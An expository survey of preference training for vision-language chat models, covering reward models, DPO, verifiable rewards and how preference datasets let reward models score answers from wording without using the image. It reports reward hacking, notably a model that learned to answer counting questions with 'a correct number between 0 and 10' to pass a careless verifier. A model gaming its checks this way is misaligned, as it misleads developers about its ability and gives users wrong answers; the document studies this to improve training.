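# Open questions in aligning vision-language chat models: reward hacking and the measurement of preference quality

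## How vision-language chat models are trained on preferences

A vision-language chat model is a language model that takes images as well as text and can converse about both. People use these models to read charts, transcribe documents, describe photographs and solve geometry problems from diagrams. The models first learn by imitation from very large collections of text and images. Developers then score the models' own answers and adjust the models to score higher. This later stage shapes much of how the models answer, including how long their answers are and how readily they express uncertainty. The scores may come from people who choose between two answers, from another model trained to predict such choices, or from an automatic check against a known solution.

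All of these scores are proxies for whether a person who could see the picture and knew the subject would call the answer good, which is harder to measure. Text-only models have the same problem, but with images, a score can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the picture. Researchers have not settled how often this happens or how it affects the trained model.

### How an image reaches the language model

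Most current designs have three parts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a typical one. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows. A small network called the projector (also called a merger or adaptor) converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens in one sequence with the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its answer one token at a time.

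Vision-language models compress the encoder's output before it reaches the language model. Qwen3-VL's projector merges each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token, while extra connections carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes a model that compresses sixteen to one but receives several close-up crops along with a view of the whole image. Detail lost in compression is unavailable to the chat model and to any model of the same build that later scores its answers.

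The effect of a reward also depends on which parts of the model are still being trained. The Qwen team first trained the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, and then all three parts together. Later stages often freeze the encoder again. ByteDance's Seed team did so for the supervised stage in *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), and StepFun updated only the language model throughout reinforcement learning. In StepFun's set-up, a reward can change how the language model uses the visual tokens, but it cannot train the encoder to detect a small object that it misses. The policy (the chat model in training) can at best learn to hedge about such an object, and it may learn to guess if the reward favours confident answers.

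### Examples first, then preferences

A model fresh from pretraining predicts the next token and does little else. Give it a quiz question and it may carry on with more quiz questions, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out. Supervised fine-tuning comes next: developers show the model instructions together with good responses and train it to imitate them. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and a demonstrated answer $y$, the loss is the average surprise at each token of the demonstration, a form that *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) writes out for these models:

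$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The datasets can be fairly small. Qwen3-VL's had about 1.2 million examples, a third of them pure text, and Seed1.5-VL's included about 50,000 multimodal examples.

In imitation training, the supervised loss raises the probability of whatever the demonstration contains, with no way to mark an invented detail as worse than a harmless change of wording. For example, a model might be given a photo that shows only a dog asleep on a green sofa, with the question "What is the dog lying on?" One possible answer is "A green sofa." Another is "The dog is lying on a green sofa, with a red ball beside its front paws," which invents the ball. A preference pair can mark that answer as worse, because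 it consists of two answers to the same image and question, with a label for the better one. Here the label should go to the short answer.

The textbook order is pretraining, supervised examples, preferences, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, but actual pipelines vary the later steps. StepFun trains on checkable tasks first and on preferences afterwards. Seed mixes both kinds of prompt in every batch, then adds the best results to the supervised data and trains again. It repeated this cycle four times for the released model. The Qwen team trains its model to imitate a stronger one between the supervised stage and reinforcement learning. This round uses only text, yet the team reports better reasoning on multimodal tasks afterwards, so a good part of what looks like visual skill in such a model comes from its language component.

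### From choices to a score

People cannot label every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict the labels. In the classic form it is a vision-language model with its word output replaced by a single number, $r_\phi(I, q, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, turns a difference between two such numbers into a probability that the answer $y_w$ wins against the answer $y_l$:

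$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, q) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,q,y_w) - r_\phi(I,q,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,q,y_w) - r_\phi(I,q,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model gives "A green sofa" a score of 2.0 and the answer with the ball 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the short answer is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller preferred the fuller answer, the loss is 1.17 and training raises the score of the answer with the invented ball.

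The loss depends only on the label and the difference between scores. The reward model takes the image as an input, but nothing in the loss requires the scores to depend on it. If the wording of the answers is enough to predict most of the labels, a reward model can reach a low loss while barely using the image.

Some teams no longer use this form. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, distinguishes scalar models of the Bradley-Terry kind from generative ones, which write out a judgement in words. The Seed team chose a model similar to the generative kind, which reads both answers and outputs a token naming the better one. They found it more robust than a Bradley-Terry model. They run each comparison in both orders because vision-language models tend to favour an answer for its position. *MSRL* (2026) trains the reward model itself by reinforcement learning, with one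 point for the right output format and one for a correct choice, which for any reward model means a choice that agrees with the label.

### From a score to a better-scoring model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to earn high scores while staying close to the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,q)}\big[r_\phi(I,q,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid I,q)\big)$$

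The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has drifted from its starting point. Training penalizes this drift because the reward model learned from answers of a certain kind and has to extrapolate when scoring very different ones. Developers took this method from text models, and LLaVA-RLHF (2023) was an early example of its use with images.

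The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,q)\,e^{r_\phi(I,q,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model assigns equal probability to the two answers about the dog, and ignore all others. With $\beta = 1$, the reward gap of 0.8 gives odds of $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2 to 1, for the short answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^{8}$, roughly 3,000 to 1, so a mild preference in the reward model becomes near-certainty in the policy. If the reward model had the two scores reversed, the chat model with $\beta = 0.1$ would mention the red ball almost every time.

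In practice, developers approach this solution in steps. At each step they sample answers, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each step and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling. Its inventors turned the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the image and the question. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers, and what remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

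$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid I,q)}\right)\right]$$

The same 69% preference for "A green sofa" at $\beta = 0.1$ again requires the policy to shift the odds between the answers by a factor of about 3,000. Errors in the labels reach the policy directly, with no scoring model in between to inspect. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

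Two further abbreviations, RLVR and GRPO, often turn up together, though they concern different things. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is about where the score comes from. A rule compares the answer with a reference, and in the version that *HopChain* (2026) gives for vision-language models, a match earns 1 and anything else 0. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is about what to do with the score. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and rates each against the others, which makes PPO's critic unnecessary:

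$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

StepFun uses verifiable rewards with PPO, so the two do come apart.

In the dog example, the reference answer is "sofa", and the four sampled answers are "a green sofa", the longer answer with the red ball, "a bed" and "the floor". A rule that looks for the reference scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the formula turns these scores into +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO then applies one value to every token of an answer, as *ASTERISM* (2026) notes, so the words "red ball" are reinforced exactly as much as "green sofa". If all four samples mention the sofa, their values are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

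### What current models train on

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe training with a mixture of rewards. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, describes its difficulties unusually frankly.

| Report | Tasks with a checkable answer | Open-ended tasks | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, May 2025 | Rules that match answers, patterns or boxes | Generative reward model, trained on human rankings and synthetic ones | PPO variant |
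| *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, July 2025 | Separate rules for each domain, often with a language model as fallback | Reward model that scores the final answer | GRPO |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, November 2025 | Rules and code execution | Qwen2.5-VL-72B or Qwen3 as judge, with a reference answer | SAPO, a related method |
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, January 2026 | Box overlap and distance; a language model compares answers | Generative reward model that compares with a stronger model's answer, plus penalties | PPO |

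Later reports continue in this direction. Z.ai's *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) trains on more than 30 task categories at once, with a reward system that combines the outputs of rules and model judges. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) begins with DPO, a preference loss, plus a second loss, but the labels on its image answers record correctness rather than human preferences.

Some direct evidence supports mixing rule-based and learned rewards. *BaseReward* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with GRPO under three schemes: a rule alone, a learned reward model alone, and a hybrid that first checks for an exact match with the known answer. The hybrid gave the most consistent improvement. The test covered one small model, on datasets with reference answers, and the developers were testing their own reward model.

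The KL penalty in the RLHF formula has nearly disappeared in practice. Seed sets its coefficient $\beta$ to 0.00001 for prompts scored by the reward model, to guard against exploitation of that model, and to zero for prompts with checkable answers. The GLM team dropped the penalty entirely. They found that vision-language models drift faster than text models during reinforcement learning, but that restraining this drift visibly limited what the models learned. Seed's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a coefficient that small can hardly restrain drift by itself. Presumably, drift is limited mainly by the clipping of each update and the point at which training stops. StepFun adds specific penalties, such as a reward of zero for any answer with a fabricated reference or link.

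All this comes from developers who publish their recipes, most of them Chinese. It may not describe the others.

### Reward hacking, and what the image adds

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^{\star}(x,y)$ for what developers actually want from an answer $y$ to an input $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy reward used in training. The difference, $r^{\star} - \tilde r$, is the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards answers that raise the proxy while true quality falls. A looser definition, which is more convenient for chat models, also counts cases where the proxy rises and quality stays the same. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

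The GLM team ran into a clear case. After more than 500 training steps against a careless verifier, their model had learned to answer counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model that checked the answers accepted it. (The same team also recorded the damage that one weak verifier can do to all the other tasks.)

That trick would work just as well without a picture, but an image changes where the evidence lies. In a text task, the question, the answer and often the source material are all text, so a checker can read all of it. For the dog on the sofa, the only evidence about the ball is in the pixels, while the answer is text and nearly all the easy ways to check it use only text. StepFun's verifier for general visual tasks is GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that accepts only text. StepFun's team says it catches correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning,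 and it may well detect an answer that contradicts itself, but it cannot detect that the sofa is otherwise empty. The Qwen team also used a text-only model to judge whether final answers were right when they trained their model to call tools while working on questions about images.

These checks use the image only indirectly, through a reference answer that a person wrote or a model generated while viewing it. Box rewards likewise rely on an annotation of the image. The checker divides the overlap between the model's box and an annotated box by the total area the two cover. A reference covers only what its writer thought to include, though, and writers don't usually list objects that are absent from the image.

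Reasoning before the answer widens the gap further. Seed removes the chat model's written reasoning before the reward model scores the answer, to let the chat model explore. Claims in the reasoning about the picture therefore have no direct effect on the score.

Developers filter out some questions that don't require the image. The Qwen team discarded maths problems that a model could solve with the image withheld, and the Seed team removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone or from the text plus a caption. Both filters apply to problems with a definite answer, where it is easy to tell whether the model has solved them. The filters check whether a question requires the image, but not whether the score for an answer depends on it.

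### Three ways a score can go wrong

If a vision-language judge, or a reward model that receives the photo, scores the short answer 1.2 and the answer that mentions the ball 2.0, at least three different faults could produce those scores.

The judge may have misperceived the image. A fold in a cushion might look like a ball at low resolution, or compression into visual tokens might have blurred that corner of the sofa. A sharper encoder or a closer crop would help.

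The judge may also have perceived the image correctly but not used what it saw. When asked directly whether there is a ball in the photo, the model answers no, yet it still prefers the longer answer when it compares the two. A better encoder would not fix this, but requiring the judge to check each claim against the picture before scoring might. Asking directly is the natural way to distinguish this fault from misperception, but a pointed question may itself draw out a detail that played no part in the scoring. A "no" therefore shows little more than that the information was available to the judge.

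The remaining possibility is that the judge and the image are both fine, but the label rewarded something other than truth. If the people who compared answers liked full, friendly ones and seldom checked the image for the ball, even a reward model that perceived images perfectly would learn to score the answer mentioning the ball higher. It would be predicting its labels accurately, so only different labels would fix the problem. Rules that never receive the image also belong here, because they cannot misperceive it and they reward agreement with a reference.

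Errors by the reward model and the annotators can compound. To speed up labelling, the Seed team had the latest version of its reward model rank the answers first, as guidance for the human annotators. The annotators also had to mark hallucinations, so they had good reason to look at the picture. But if an annotator trusts the suggested ranking and overlooks the reward model's mistake about what the picture shows, that mistake becomes a label, and the next reward model is trained on it.

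## Preference data and reward models that ignore the image

A reward model learns whatever predicts its labels, so its faults start with the method used to make the preference pairs. Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists human-labelled sets of 1,400, 10,000 and 16,000 examples, and one of 120,000. Many developers have looked for cheaper labels, and each method introduces its own patterns into the text.

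### Four ways to make a pair

The simplest substitute for a human labeller is a stronger model. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) gathered about 82,000 prompts and collected answers to each from at least four of 12 models. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they marked the one with the higher average rating as preferred and discarded ties. This produced 399,400 pairs for about 0.4 cents per prompt.

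Averaging the ratings lets a high score on one quality offset a low score on another. Ethics ratings hardly vary on ordinary photos, so in effect an extra point for helpfulness makes up for a point lost on faithfulness. Suppose that, for the image of the dog on the sofa, "A green sofa" gets 3 for helpfulness and 5 for faithfulness, while the answer with the invented red ball gets 5 and 4. If both get 5 for ethics, the answer with the invented ball wins by 4.67 to 4.33.

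Two models were asked to name the main objects in a photo from a barn. One wrote a rambling paragraph, and the other answered that they were a cow and a calf. GPT-4V flagged the paragraph's false claim that the picture was black and white, but still gave it an average score of 4.0. It gave the short answer 2.3 because, according to its assessment, there was no calf. All the human annotators disagreed with the choice and objected to invented details such as ear tags. In another case, GPT-4V failed to detect a clock on a wall and marked down the answer that mentioned it. Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses", a tendency of automated judges called informativeness bias. Length alone is a poor substitute for these labels, though, since a model they trained to prefer the longest answer every time performed worse overall than before that training.

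These labels may also reflect which model wrote the answer. GPT-4V was one of the 12 models, and it rated its own answers 4.70 on average, against 3.95 for the runner-up. Its answers probably were better, but a reward model trained on such pairs can do well by recognising GPT-4V's prose without checking it against the image.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, created preference pairs without judging which answer was better. Their method, POVID, takes 17,000 existing answers as correct and has GPT-4V add errors to them: wrong relations, wrong colours, and objects that often appear with the ones in the photo. For example, GPT-4V added fishing poles to a description of two men in a boat. The edited answer is always labelled as worse, so the label records which text GPT-4V edited, and any habit in its editing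 will predict the label.

The "correct" answers in these pairs are not fully reliable either. They come from LLaVA-Instruct, where a language model wrote them from text descriptions of the photos. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) warn in *RLHF-V* that data made this way inevitably contains hallucinations.

Yu and colleagues had human annotators correct answers from a model called Muffin, rewriting only the segments that were wrong. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The team chose this method because annotators usually could not agree on how to rank two long answers with different strengths, and because a ranking doesn't show what the right answer would have been. They also expected it to prevent reward hacking. They argued that if two texts differ only where one was wrong, the difference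 should contain no shallow features that correlate with the label, but this testable claim has not held up well.

The largest human annotation effort is *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 30,000 questions, which yielded 120,000 preference pairs. Questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. Annotators also explained their judgments, and the team used these explanations to train a reward model that writes a critique before it scores an answer.

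Even here, labels can reflect something other than truth. Annotators inserted a deliberate error into one answer when all the answers to a question were equally good, and wrote a correct answer themselves when all were equally bad. Both practices reintroduce traces of editing. The guidelines also reserve their top grade for visual faithfulness for descriptions that are exceptionally precise and "include useful additional details". Read literally, this rule denies "A green sofa" full marks for faithfulness, although every word of it is true.

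### Taking the images away

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested how much of this a reward model picks up. They trained separate Bradley-Terry reward models on VLFeedback, POVID and a later, larger release of RLHF-V with about 5,300 training prompts. They built each one from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model from 2024, freezing the vision encoder and training the projector, the language model and the new scoring layer. They then repeated the experiment with the images removed from training, testing, or both. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs from the same dataset on which the reward model agreed with the label.

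| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

Reward models trained and tested without images score an average of 1.2 points lower, so nearly all the labels in these datasets that a model can predict with the images can also be predicted from the text. The reward models in the last row were trained with images, yet they lost only 2.8 points when tested without them. For most pairs, the text alone was enough to reproduce their choices.

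A text-only reward model can rightly penalize an answer that contradicts itself or dodges the question, since such an answer is worse whatever the image shows. But it is hard to believe that these flaws settle 85% of visual disputes. Li, Xie and colleagues had people judge 200 VLFeedback pairs with the images in view, and their judgments matched GPT-4V's labels 76% of the time. The text-only reward model matched such labels 85% of the time. The samples differ, and the reward model had the advantage of training on GPT-4V's choices. Still, it seems to have learned a good deal about GPT-4V's preferences that has little to do with the images.

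The 85.5% on RLHF-V is awkward for Yu and colleagues, because minimal human corrections were supposed to leave no shallow features. One such feature is length, since the corrected answer is longer in 67.8% of pairs. Another may be recurring patterns in the drafts, which Muffin wrote. If Muffin regularly hallucinates the same objects in the same kinds of scene, a text-only model can learn to score those phrases lower. It would then have learned something real about Muffin's errors, but this would be of little use for scoring other models' answers.

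### Moving to another dataset

A shortcut does no visible harm when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore tested each reward model on the two datasets it was not trained on, with images throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
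| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The text-only models average 91.4% accuracy on the datasets they were trained on and 68.1% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. The worst case is the model trained on POVID, which has perfect accuracy on POVID but scores below chance on RLHF-V. Length may be part of the reason. POVID's preferred answer is the longer one in only 31.5% of pairs, so a model that learned to give shorter answers higher scores would do badly on RLHF-V. But length can't be the whole reason, because balancing the test sets for length only slightly reduced the text-only models' accuracy on their own datasets.

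The amount of data also explains little. A reward model trained on just 3,000 VLFeedback prompts averaged 78.8 on the other two datasets, almost the same as one trained on 79,000.

Low accuracy on a new dataset could have many causes, so Li, Wen and colleagues devised a measure that singles out reliance on wording. They call it Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). Take a reward model $r$ trained with images on one dataset, and a text-only reward model $r_t$ trained on the same dataset from the same starting weights. Run both on a second dataset, and split its pairs according to whether $r_t$ agrees with the label. Then

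$$\text{SFD} = \text{accuracy of } r \text{ where } r_t \text{ is right} \;-\; \text{accuracy of } r \text{ where } r_t \text{ is wrong}.$$

Suppose the second dataset has 400 pairs and the text-only model judges 240 of them correctly. If the model with images is right on 204 of those 240 (85%) and on 72 of the other 160 (45%), its SFD is the difference, 40 points. A reward model that judged every pair correctly from the picture would have an SFD of zero. Across the six combinations of training and test set, the actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5, with a mean of 39.5.

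I would not attribute all 39.5 points to shortcuts.

Some pairs are hard or mislabeled, and any two reward models will tend to fail on them together, even if both rely on the image. The three datasets also differ in what their labels record. VLFeedback's labels favor overall quality, while those in the other two favor the absence of particular errors, so part of the drop from 91.4 to 68.1 may be legitimate disagreement about which answer is better. The experiment with the images removed is the more direct evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

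POVID's preference pairs contain a shortcut for reward models. When GPT-4V inserts an error into an answer, it often adds unrequested description too. In one published pair, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The preferred answer says yes, while the altered one says no and adds an ice field, distant buildings and a vast snowy landscape. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can score well by penalising the extra description. Li, Wen and colleagues checked this by slightly rewording both answers in a POVID pair, and neither the text-only model nor the one with images still gave the correct answer the higher score.

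Such a reward model would probably judge the dog-on-the-sofa example correctly, because the red ball is an extra detail. But it would also penalize a response for mentioning the ball even if the photo showed one.

### Giving more weight to pairs that wording gets wrong

The remedy that Li, Wen and colleagues propose turns the text-only model into a detector. They train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights, one with images and one without. For each pair they compute the usual Bradley-Terry loss of both, $\mathcal{L}$ with the image and $\mathcal{L}_t$ without, and multiply the first by a weight:

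$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

The weight is high when the wording misleads and the image helps. Suppose "A green sofa" is labeled the better answer, but the text-only model scores a longer answer 1.0 higher, for a loss of 1.31. If the model with images scores the short answer 0.5 higher, its loss is 0.47 and the weight is 0.73. In a second pair, the text-only model already scores the right answer 3.0 higher, for a loss of 0.05, and the model with images again scores it 0.5 higher. The weight is then 0.09, so the first pair counts about eight times as much as the second. The team discards the text-only model after training, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than before.

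Average cross-dataset accuracy rose from 68.1 to 78.5, while within-dataset accuracy fell slightly, from 91.4 to 90.2. SFD fell in all six combinations. Smaller versions of InternVL2 also improved, by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 6.8 at 4 billion. Two fixes that are more obvious helped less. Larger models trained on POVID in the standard way still did poorly on RLHF-V, and splitting each image into 12 tiles instead of 6 barely reduced SFD.

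Reweighting also affected the answers chosen with a reward model. The team sampled 64 answers per question from InternVL2-8B, kept the one with the highest reward score, and had GPT-4o grade the results. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, answers scored 43.4 without selection. Selecting with the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with reweighting raised it to 44.5.

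However, this method cannot fix every fault. It needs training pairs on which the wording misleads, and in POVID the text-only model was wrong on only 0.5% of test pairs (two out of 400), which leaves very little to emphasise. A shortcut that works in all three datasets would be a worse problem, because a reward model that used it would appear to generalise and no test among them could expose it. This is a practical concern because the best transfer in the table is from VLFeedback to POVID, and GPT-4V both chose the winners in VLFeedback and wrote the losers in POVID.

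Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. It makes a reward model depend more on the image, but it takes the labels as given. For the photo with the clock, GPT-4V's label marks the answer denying the clock as better. A reward model that uses the image more to predict this label is learning to repeat GPT-4V's error. When a label is wrong, both models will tend to have a high loss, which puts the weight near one half and does not discount the pair.

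### The same neglect in DPO

Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from an early version of VLFeedback, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

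DPO can teach a vision-language model an unconditional preference, meaning one that ignores the image. The DPO loss falls when the policy shifts probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and it falls just as much if the policy makes that shift for every image. If the rejected answers tend to mention red balls, the policy can learn never to mention them.

Results on MMHal-Bench call for some caution because GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the images. It compares each answer with a human-written one and a list of object categories. Yu and colleagues found these notes too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, so they used human graders instead. The lack of a difference on this benchmark between training with and without images is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, though the reward-model results of 2025 make it easier to believe.

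To make the image matter, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add a second kind of pair, in which the answer stays the same and the picture changes. With $I$ for the original image and $I'$ for a spoiled one, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid I',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid I',q)}\right).$$

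No pattern in the wording can lower this loss, because the wording is identical on both sides. In the dog example, the policy has to raise the probability of "A green sofa" more when given the whole photo than when given a small crop of it. The spoiled image that worked best was a random crop of less than 20% of the original. Unrelated images worked less well, apparently because they were too easy to distinguish from the original. Yu and colleagues had avoided cropping in their own training because a crop can remove objects that the text mentions, but mDPO uses that mismatch as its training signal.

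A third loss, the anchor, penalises the policy if the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start of training. Ordinary DPO allows this drop.

Bunny's MMHal-Bench score (out of 6) rose from 2.11 to 2.28 with ordinary DPO and to 2.96 with mDPO. mDPO scored 2.36 without the image loss and 2.50 without the anchor, so the two work better together than either does alone. About half of the gain over DPO came from questions with a false premise about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Scores on questions about attributes such as colour fell slightly. On AMBER, another benchmark, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 58.9% to 37.7%, but the share of the picture's objects that the model mentioned also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement in accuracy may come from saying less.

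Later work is less encouraging about how well mDPO's gains generalize. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023. On POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, mDPO changed scores by at most 0.1 points. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the score fell from 64.1 to 59.0. The original tests used free-form answers and already showed smaller gains on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so both sets of results can be right. Xing and colleagues were also promoting a rival method.

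Their alternative replaces the random crop with a similar photo from the training set. They also use this photo to produce the rejected answer. A stronger model writes a good answer, GPT-4o mini blanks out the objects, attributes and relations, and the model in training fills the gaps while looking at the wrong photo. In one example, the description of a man and his dog on a beach changes from "jogging or walking" to "walking or standing". Such errors are closer to those a model makes by itself than fishing poles in a boat are. The method raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 67.7, but its gain on POPE with this model was also only about half a point at best.

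Like reweighting, the extra loss on image pairs relies on the chosen answer fitting the original photo. The loss uses only that answer, so if the chosen answer is the one with the invented ball, the policy is trained to associate the ball with that photo.

### Making the two answers sound alike

Another approach is to remove the shortcuts before training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *DT2IT-MRM* that the chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from the stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognise their style. They object to VLFeedback because GPT-4V ranked the answers without a reference, and a judge that cannot answer a question itself cannot reliably rank answers to it.

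For each prompt, one model picked at random from a pool of six writes all the candidate answers, so the winner and loser come from the same model. GPT-5.2 scores the candidates on six criteria using a reference answer, once side by side and once individually, and a pair is kept only if the same answer wins both times. If all the candidates are poor, another model uses the reference to write a better one. If all are good, the original model answers again from a copy of the image with noise added, which produces a worse answer in the same style. The result is 337,000 pairs about single images.

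The team then trained one reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF and another on 50,000 of the new pairs. The MM-RLHF model scored 94.7% on the benchmark drawn from that same dataset, but 51.2% on VL-RewardBench, which comes from another source. The model trained on the new pairs scored 77.1% and 75.9%. On a third test, Multimodal RewardBench, the two models were much closer, at 75.7% and 78.0%. So a reward model trained on careful human rankings can still score much lower on tests from other sources, as Li, Wen and colleagues found with AI-made and corrected pairs, though the size of the drop depends on the test.

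It is less clear which change helped. Besides having a single author for both answers to each prompt, the new data has newer answers, a stronger judge and reference answers. The ablations start from data that already has a single author per prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of that change. Matching the style of the two answers removes a cue the reward model could use instead of the image, but the ablations don't include a run with the images removed, which would help show whether the model uses them.

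Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also clean older datasets, including VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF. Several existing reward models vote on each pair. Among the pairs where the vote contradicts the label, the team reverses the labels of the half with the strongest opposition. They then check every pair with their own reward model. If its result differs from the label, a group of vision-language models compares the two responses in both orders, and the majority decides the label. Adding the uncleaned data lowered overall accuracy on three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding the cleaned data raised it to 80.5%.

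This procedure is in tension with the 2025 reweighting. Li, Wen and colleagues treat pairs as especially valuable when the text-only model contradicts the label, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues treat pairs as probably mislabelled when existing reward models contradict it. If those reward models rely on wording, the two sets of pairs will overlap, and the cleaning will reverse labels that could have corrected that reliance. Which approach is right depends on how many of the disputed labels are wrong, and someone would have to check them against the photos.

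### When the fuller answer is less accurate

An annotator who checks the image may find that the longer answer about the dog contains a mistake but also more useful information. Datasets differ on which answer should win, often implicitly. VLFeedback weighs helpfulness and faithfulness equally. MM-RLHF leaves the overall ranking to the annotator, with a written justification. In DT2IT-MRM, GPT-5.2 decides for each prompt how much accuracy should count against completeness and four other criteria. RLHF-V avoids the choice by correcting the fuller answer, so that the winner is both full and accurate. That works well for training, but it doesn't show how a reward model should rank two flawed answers, which is most of what the model will have to do.

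Always ranking accuracy first would let "There is a dog" beat a rich description with one wrong colour, while averaging accuracy and usefulness equally could let a useful answer win despite a serious error. How much weight accuracy should get depends on what the reader will do with the answer. An invented ball is harmless in a holiday caption, but an invented handrail could injure a blind person who relies on the description. Labelling accuracy and usefulness separately would preserve both judgements and let whoever trains the model choose the weights. VLFeedback and MM-RLHF both collect separate ratings, but these may not be independent. In VLFeedback the two sets of scores have nearly the same distribution, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that answers that seem helpful also get higher scores for faithfulness.

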